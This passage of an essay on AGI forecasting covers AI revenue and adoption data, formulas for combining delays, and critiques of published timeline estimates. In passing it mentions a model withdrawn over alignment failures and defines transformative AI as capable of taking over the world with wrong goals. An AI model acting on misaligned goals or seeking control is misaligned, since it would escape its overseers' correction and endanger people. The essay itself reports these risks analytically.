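Since early 2023, Nvidia's revenue had been growing by about the amount in the last row, but Erdil considered the forecast in that row far too pessimistic. The actual rise in the year to July 2026 was about $200 billion. The slowdown he expected had not begun, and one year without it brings the middle forecast seven years closer. One bad year could push it further away again.

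The $20 trillion threshold is also doubtful. If AI did remote work for a tenth of human wages, full automation would bring in only $2 trillion, which revenue that doubled every year would reach by the end of 2028. Erdil expects no such discount at first. He points out that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at research tasks with many steps. He expects AI's cost advantage to shrink as it takes on work that human brains do well.

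Nvidia's revenue measures spending on AI rather than earnings from it. Reuters put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July 2026, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion in mid-August. If that combined $105 billion grew at the rates Todd found for 2024 and 2025, it would reach $20 trillion between 2030 and 2031. The two companies' combined revenue is smaller than Nvidia's but growing faster, and few people would expect either growth rate to last that long.

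Erdil also noticed that AI revenue per chip had stayed near $10,000 a year since ChatGPT appeared, and saw no reason for it to rise dramatically before AI had automated much of the economy. The ratio still held at the end of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $29 billion in annualised revenue and the equivalent of 2.9 million H100 chips. By the next summer they would have needed 3.6 times as many chips to keep it steady, but their spending on computing was growing only three- to fourfold a year. Revenue per chip had therefore probably risen considerably, which counts against this part of his case.

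His remaining arguments depend less on sales. He puts a human brain at 10^15 operations a second, about the same as one H100, and supposes that AI will need at least as much computing power as the people it replaces. All human brains together would then have some 2,000 times the computing power of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024. If the stock of chips kept tripling each year, as it roughly did in 2025, it would close that gap in about seven years. Erdil's 20-year figure assumes slower growth, and estimates of the brain's computing power differ enormously. He also gave only a 10% chance that AI software progress would speed up tenfold within a decade without much more computing power. METR's findings at Anthropic make some acceleration more likely than it seemed in 2025, although a doubling is much less than the tenfold increase he considered.

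### How much people use AI in 2026

Many people use AI at work, but fewer have delegated much of their work to it. According to Finance.ua's *ИИ уже используют в 80% профессий, но есть важная проблема*, 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for work in May 2026. Four out of five occupations had more than a fifth of their workers using it, but only about one in six had more than 70%.

Companies report less AI use. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of a large sample of firms, the share reporting that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). The survey counts firms, so a bakery that writes adverts with a chatbot counts as much as a bank that has automated its back office. Employees may also use AI without the survey respondent knowing.

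McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it has little reason to understate AI's effect, which makes the flat profit figure more believable.

AI's effects on jobs have been small too. A 2026 poll of 1,250 employed American adults found that about 3% had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). Twice as many had found a job that AI created, and 9% had received a promotion linked to AI. The poll excluded people without jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another.

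Software development is a clear example of the gap between AI use and results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not increase correspondingly.

### Why output lags behind

A simple formula explains much of that shortfall. If coding makes up a share a of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part s times as fast, the whole speeds up by a factor of

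1 / (1 − a + a/s).

If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast (s = 2.8, a 180% increase) and releases 1.3 times as fast, then coding originally took up 36% of the time needed for a release (a = 36%). Even instant coding would then make releases only 1.6 times as fast, until AI also took over design, testing and dealing with customers. The calculation is rough, because 180% is the top of the range and producing more code doesn't necessarily mean working faster.

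Human review imposes a similar limit. Suppose an AI gets a task right with probability p, checking its answer takes a fraction v of the time the task used to take, and a person redoes every failure by hand. The time people spend is then

v + (1 − p),

as a fraction of the original. If p is 90% and v is 50%, people still spend 60% of their old time on the task. Raising reliability to 99% only lowers this to 51%, because the checking remains. To gain much more, the organisation has to check less, and it will do so only if it trusts the system and can afford the mistakes that slip through.

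Liability makes widespread adoption harder. Lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that AI had invented had to answer for them in court, while the model's developer did not. A firm that must answer for a model's errors may keep paying people to check the model's work long after its average error rate has fallen below a human's.

Scientists do a lot of this checking. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checks or revisions. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. Over half of the average scientist's messages concerned only reading and writing. Even so, 98% of those surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Liao,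 Shan and Chatterji work for OpenAI, and they sampled people who had signed up for the company's plan for academics.

Besides the public opposition to data centres, workers have their own reasons to resist AI. Qazinform's *AI could boost U.S. GDP by up to 32% by 2030* describes three scenarios from the Anthropic Institute, the developer's research arm. In the most extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is then 32.4% higher than it would be without AI, but wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower, and 17.9% of the people who started in those occupations are unemployed. Transfers of about 9% of GDP could make up these workers' losses, but no earlier technology brought compensation on that scale. An employee who expects this outcome has little incentive to teach a system how the office works in practice.

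The economists' three scenarios have no probabilities attached and are not presented as forecasts. But in all three, people still do more than half of today's cognitive work, so none reaches AGI by 2030 if AGI is defined by the work AI actually does.

### The case for fast adoption

Most of these obstacles come from fitting an incomplete tool into work that people designed for themselves. An AI that could do everything a remote employee does would be much easier to fit in. Companies already give new remote employees an account, a manager and a few weeks to learn, and they could do the same for an AI. What one copy learned about a company's systems would be available to every other copy. The AI could also do much of the work of installing itself, which is why Astral Codex Ten says the diffusion gap might be short.

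If this is right, the slow gains of 2026 are weak evidence of how quickly companies would adopt AGI, because they come from weaker systems. Adoption could be gradual until AI can do whole jobs, then speed up sharply. However, a human remote employee can also lose a licence or be taken to court, and clients know whom to blame. Work that depends on this accountability would probably move to AI later, even if AI could do it perfectly.

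AI developers can start using their own systems without waiting for anyone else. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for its own use. AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI did largely by itself, with only broad human oversight, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. These figures are self-reported, and Naam's comparison with real research tasks suggests that much difficult work remains. But they show AI being adopted within months at a company whose staff build the tool, know its faults and face no outside regulator when they use it on their own code.

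AI that speeds up research can therefore hasten AGI even if very few people use it. The Census series could stay at 22% for years while a few thousand people at frontier developers used AI for nearly everything.

### How slow sales could delay research

Those developers still have to pay for chips, and this is the likeliest way for slow adoption to delay the capability date. Investors can cover the bill for a time, but suppose they eventually limit a developer's computing budget to some multiple of its revenue. The budget then grows only as fast as sales. If revenue grows by a factor of r each year, a tenfold larger budget takes

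ln(10) / ln(r) years.

That is 20 months if revenue grows fourfold and 40 months if it only doubles. Better chips and algorithms would make up part of the difference, as they do when local opposition blocks a data centre.

Slow adoption has not had this effect so far. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion the year before. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. In September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Anthropic had too few chips to meet demand. It had prepared for revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but Amodei said they grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026.

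Spending has nevertheless far exceeded sales. If it lasts five years, $725 billion of equipment has to bring in $145 billion a year to recover its cost, before electricity, staff or profit. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $105 billion in annualised revenue that summer. This comparison overstates the gap a little, because the four companies also use the equipment for advertising, ordinary cloud services and their own AI products. But the four will want to spend more in 2027, and the 63% of companies in McKinsey's survey that see no effect on profit could decide to pay less for AI.

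A fall in investment would take a while to affect AI laboratories, because they order chips well in advance and the chips already installed keep running regardless of share prices. A crash in early 2027 would therefore do little to delay SAR if it was due that year. But it could delay AGI by years if AGI still needed several more tenfold increases in computing power, because investors who had just lost money would be slow to fund them.

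## Combining the delays in one forecast

A fall in investment, a ban on data centres or a long series of safety tests could each postpone AGI. To turn a conditional forecast, such as the AI Futures Project's for 2027, into an all-things-considered one, a forecaster has to estimate how likely delays of different lengths are and add those delays to the date the trend gives.

### Adding a distribution of delays

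Let T₀ be the time until AGI if the trend continues, and D the delay. AGI then arrives after

T = T₀ + D.

Both quantities are uncertain, so a forecaster needs a range for each. Suppose D takes the values d₁, d₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and F(t) is the chance that AGI would arrive within t years without any delay. If the delay doesn't depend on T₀, then

P(T ≤ t) = p₁ × F(t − d₁) + p₂ × F(t − d₂) + …

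The probabilities in this table are an illustration, not an estimate.

| Delay | Probability | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0 |
| Six months | 25% | 1.5 months |
| Three years | 10% | 3.6 months |
| Ten years | 5% | 6 months |

The mean delay is about 11 months, but the median is zero because the chance of no delay is above 50%. A pause that has a 5% chance of happening accounts for more than half of the mean.

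Suppose also that, without delays, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within two years, 50% within four and 90% within eight (a lognormal distribution). The next table adds the delays. Its last column also includes a 30% chance that progress goes twice as fast as the trend implies.

| Years until the chance of AGI reaches | Trend alone | With delays | With delays and possible faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|
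| 10% | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 10.3 | 9.4 |
| 95% | 9.7 | 13.2 | 12.4 |

The delays move the median date later by seven to eight months and the 95% date by nearly three and a half years. Rare long pauses mostly lengthen the tail. If the longest pause lasted 50 years instead of ten, the mean delay would rise to almost three years, but the median date would stay at 4.6 years, because either pause puts AGI after the median date and the median does not depend on how far after.

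Faster progress divides the remaining time instead of subtracting a fixed amount from it. If progress goes m times as fast as the trend, the time remaining is T = T₀/m + D, where T₀ is the time remaining on the trend and D is the total delay. In the example, the chance of faster progress cancels the effect of the delays on the median but not on the later dates, so the claim that delays and accelerations roughly balance may be true only of the median.

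Forecasters can easily underrate accelerations. In August 2026, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7 times by November. Lifland and colleagues later inferred a speedup of that size from METR's report. But a forecaster who extends the faster trend measured since October 2025 has already included that acceleration and should add only any further acceleration. Lifland and colleagues' simplest extrapolation, which keeps the recent pace constant, puts SAR in July or September 2027. Their full model, filtered to match METR's estimate, gives February 2027, partly because it lets automation speed up research further.

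### Delays that overlap

Suppose a developer needs four extra months for safety tests, three for security work and six to get power for a new data centre. It loses 13 months if it does these one after another, but only six if it does them all at once. In the second case, adding the three delays would more than double the true figure.

The chance that delays occur together also matters. In this table, each of two possible delays has a 20% chance of happening and would last 12 months.

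| How the delays relate | Chance of any delay | Chance of 24 months | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other, independent | 36% | 4% | 4.8 months |
| One after the other, always both or neither | 20% | 20% | 4.8 months |
| At the same time, independent | 36% | None | 4.3 months |
| At the same time, always both or neither | 20% | None | 2.4 months |

Adding the mean delays gives the right mean for the total delay only when the delays happen one after another. Even then, the sum doesn't show whether the risk of losing two years is 4% or 20%.

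Forecasters can also count the same delay more than once, under different names. If an accident leads to a law and the law requires longer tests, then "accidents", "regulation" and "testing" may all refer to the same months of delay.

### Rivalry and accidents

Rivalry between developers affects several delays at once. It tends to shorten testing, and the safety-race models suggest that it makes developers less careful, which makes accidents more likely. An accident then lengthens testing and increases public support for a pause.

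Suppose, for illustration, that a political pause lasts three years, and that its probability is 5% without an accident and 40% after one. An accident without a pause adds six months of testing. If there is a pause, developers can do the testing during it, so this adds no further delay. With neither an accident nor a pause, developers spend two extra months on tests if competition is loose and none if it is close.

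| | Loose competition | Close competition |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of a pause | 12% | 15.5% |
| Median delay | 2 months | None |
| Mean delay | 6.6 months | 6.7 months |

Close competition removes the usual delay, but the mean stays almost the same because long pauses become more likely. A forecaster who treated accidents and pauses as independent would underestimate how often they occur together. With loose competition, the chance of both is 8%, whereas multiplying their separate probabilities, 20% and 12%, gives 2.4%.

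Several such events came close together in the autumn of 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #188* covers OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment failures and the White House accord on AI safety, and mentions congressional hearings and further shifts in public opinion. Their timing is a reason not to treat them as independent, though it doesn't prove that one caused another. The withdrawal also disrupted customers less than it might have, because OpenAI offered them GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that it described as close to Astra in quality.

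### An estimate of less than 1%

Forecasters can also combine obstacles by multiplying the chances of overcoming them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The paper defines transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than a person would cost. It gives each step a probability assuming the earlier steps have succeeded.

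| Step by 2043 | Type | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | Technical | 60% |
| Find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | Technical | 40% |
| Bring running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | Technical | 16% |
| Invent and mass-produce cheap, good robots | Technical | 60% |
| Greatly expand the production of chips and power | Technical | 46% |
| Avoid derailment by human regulation | Sociopolitical | 70% |
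| Avoid delay caused by AI itself | Sociopolitical | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by wars | Sociopolitical | 70% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | Sociopolitical | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by severe depressions | Sociopolitical | 95% |

The probabilities of the technical steps multiply to 1.1% and those of the sociopolitical steps to 38%, so the overall chance is 0.4%. The technical steps account for most of the pessimism, since the estimate would be only 1.1% even without wars, regulation, pandemics or depressions.

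Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explain some of the sociopolitical steps in more detail than others. They assume that a severe depression happens about once every 200 years and would have an even chance of delaying AGI past 2043, which gives the 5% risk. They expect governments to act once people fear for their jobs and security. Their main worry about war is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which could stop most of the world's production of AI chips. They also think an expensive early AGI might advise people to slow down.

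They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps with an 80% chance each have an 11% chance of all succeeding, and at 93% each the chance is just under half. The multiplication is still correct if every step is necessary and every probability takes full account of the earlier steps having succeeded, so a critic has to show that one of these conditions fails.

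The learning step may not be necessary. In *AI Timelines* (2023), a written dialogue between three forecasters, Ajeya Cotra argues that AI could transform the world without learning as efficiently as people do. Its training already gives it much of what people know, and it could keep written notes of what it learns on the job. Removing this step raises the estimate from 0.4% to 1%.

Dependence between the steps also raises the estimate. An AGI that was cheap to run could help design robots and factories, and investors would be eager to pay for chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this, and that their figures assume much faster construction of chip factories and power plants than in 2023. If the critic raises the probability for robots to 90% and for chip production to 80% anyway, the estimate again goes from 0.4% to 1%. Removing the learning step as well raises it to 2.6%.

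The sociopolitical steps also depend on when the technology is ready. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2030, even a ten-year pause would not delay it past 2043, whereas a three-year pause would if AGI were otherwise due in 2041. A forecaster who expects AGI early should therefore give derailments less weight in a forecast for 2043, even if they are just as likely to happen.

Running costs matter most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, and think it 80% likely that AGI needs an amount within a factor of 10,000 of that. Erdil estimates that the brain performs 10^15, about as many as one H100 chip, which customers can rent for a few dollars an hour. If AGI needed only that much, it would already cost less than $25 an hour to run. The two estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of at least 100,000, which is too large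 a difference for agreement about politics to offset.

The definition of AGI explains much of what remains. If AGI means AI that can do most cognitive work, it does not require robots, mass production or a price below $25 an hour. Only the first two technical steps then apply, and their probabilities multiply to 24%, or 9% with the sociopolitical steps included. Even 9% is more than 20 times the published estimate, with no change to the probability of any step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders read the contest's definition as requiring deployment at scale, although its wording is mainly about what AI can be trained to do.

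Some of the technical assumptions are now out of date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AI would need new methods to quickly learn skills that people acquire through years of feedback. Developers have since used large-scale reinforcement learning to give models such skills in coding and mathematics within months, though it is less clear that a model can learn an unfamiliar job while doing it, as a person does. The cost of the work models can do has also fallen a long way. At GPT-6.1 Sol's price of $10 per million tokens (pieces of words) of output, $25 buys well over a million words. Investors have spent enormous sums on chips. Robots remain a separate problem, and nobody yet knows how many chips an AGI workforce would need.

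A reader might instead give the technical steps, in the same order, probabilities of 95%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 70%. These multiply to 22%, which the original sociopolitical figures reduce to 8%. The method still gives a fairly low probability for this demanding kind of AGI, but no longer one below 1%.

### Obstacles the trend already includes

Even a careful list of obstacles will miss some, and the three forecasters in *AI Timelines* disagreed about whether to add time for those. Their median forecasts for how long it would take until AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs were four years (Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI), 13 years (Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy) and 40 years (Erdil, then at Epoch AI).

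Cotra and Erdil thought that Kokotajlo's schedule left too little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo answered that people underestimate how long things take when they imagine a series of steps and plan each one. He didn't think the same correction applied to a measured trend. Nobody halves the slope of decades of steady improvement in computer chips to allow for surprises, because the data already include the surprises of those decades.

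He did apply a correction to scenarios he had built from steps. He could easily imagine AGI in 2025, so he doubled the wait and arrived at 2027. He was open to adding a few more years but found it very implausible that he should add 15. Someone replied that people should lengthen a forecast by multiplying it, and that adding a fixed number of years without a specific reason is a poor method.

A small calculation shows when Kokotajlo is right. Suppose obstacles have taken up 20% of developers' time so far, and a trend that includes them puts AGI four years away. If obstacles keep taking up 20%, the forecast needs no correction, because the trend already accounts for that share. If their share rises to 40%, the remaining 3.2 years of unobstructed work will take 5.3 years, so the forecaster should add 16 months to account for the increase.

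The trend since 2019 already reflects delays from chip shortages, failed experiments and GPT-4's seven-month wait before release. A forecaster should account separately for a long legal ban on training or a war over Taiwan, because neither happened in that period. Extrapolating the trend also doesn't correct for a badly chosen threshold. If AGI requires a further ability that the benchmarks don't measure, it can arrive later than forecast even if progress follows the trend exactly.

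The three also treated deliberate slowdowns differently. Kokotajlo assumed that governments and companies would delay AGI by no more than a year. Cotra included slowdowns in a long tail of slow scenarios, mainly because important technologies attract more regulation and more people with an interest in them. Erdil allowed for many factors he might be missing without relying on any particular one. Adding a full distribution of political delays to Cotra's or Erdil's forecast would therefore count some of them twice, but they could be added to Kokotajlo's.

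Some of Erdil's intermediate predictions have already proved too slow. In his median scenario, AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and individual AI companies might earn around $30 billion a year in ten years. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, and Anthropic reached $30 billion in annualised revenue in early 2026. These results favour Kokotajlo so far, but they don't settle the dispute, because Erdil expected the longest delays to come from weaknesses that AI would still have after such successes.

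### How recent forecasts turned out

Like Erdil, many forecasters expected slower progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of results. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

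| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
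| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, on a curve of this kind, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

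Earlier studies found similar errors on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in its forecasting tournament, especially superforecasters, underestimated language models' scores on three tests. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that Cotra's 2020 forecast, which centred on the 2050s, was about 20 years too late, although most of its assumptions held up well. Because AGI has not arrived, that judgment compares the forecast with newer ones.

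However, forecasters have erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score was 40%, against an actual 40.7%, but that forecasters underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. An analysis of forecasts on the website Metaculus, published by Open Philanthropy, found that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

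The AI Futures Project has erred in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and later revised this to about 75%. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research less before then. METR's report, 11 months later, suggested that this correction went in the wrong direction.

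Todd's scoring also covers one short period in which progress sped up. The forecasters all missed the same acceleration, so their errors are closer to one large mistake than to many independent ones. Most of his measures are benchmarks, and a forecast can underestimate progress on benchmarks and still overestimate it on the messier work discussed in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

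A forecaster who still uses the pre-2024 trend should probably move to an earlier date because of Todd's results. One who already uses the faster trend would count the same evidence twice by moving the date earlier again.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that the disagreement among forecasters is itself a reason to hold broad timelines, with probability spread over many years, rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people from different fields have long disagreed, and none of them is well placed to judge all the others' evidence. Someone who allows only a narrow range has to assume that almost everyone outside it is mistaken.

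Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His distribution rises to an early peak and then falls slowly, because such AI can't arrive before today but could arrive very late.

Ord shows that forecasters with short timelines often have broad distributions too. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord thinks most people would hear "four years" as something like three to five, and would feel free to complain if nothing had happened by the named year.

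METR's report came later, and Kokotajlo now expects SAR in 2027. The change supports part of Ord's argument, since forecasts that can move by years after one report were never very precise. But disagreement alone doesn't justify giving every view equal weight. Forecasters who expected slow progress have recently made larger errors on benchmarks, which is a reason to trust them somewhat less about the next few years. Those errors are much weaker evidence about the 2040s, because we can't learn much from short-term tests about whether current methods will eventually stall.

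Ord warns against picking a convenient date from the range. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. He recommends preparing for early AI while continuing work that pays off only if it comes later, such as founding a research field. Mowshowitz expects AI to advance much sooner than Ord does, but his *Quickly, There's No Time* similarly recommends plans that work if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and have a fallback if it doesn't.

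The far end of Ord's range is harder to defend. An 80% interval that ends after 100 years leaves about a 10% chance that transformative AI takes longer than that. In the illustration of delays, there was only a 5% chance of a delay of ten years or more. To justify a tail as long as Ord's, a forecaster would have to think it fairly likely that current methods will stall with no replacement for generations, or that a pause or disaster will hold AI back for as long. Seven years of data on the capability trend can't rule out either possibility, and they provide little basis for choosing between a tail of 30 years and one of 100.
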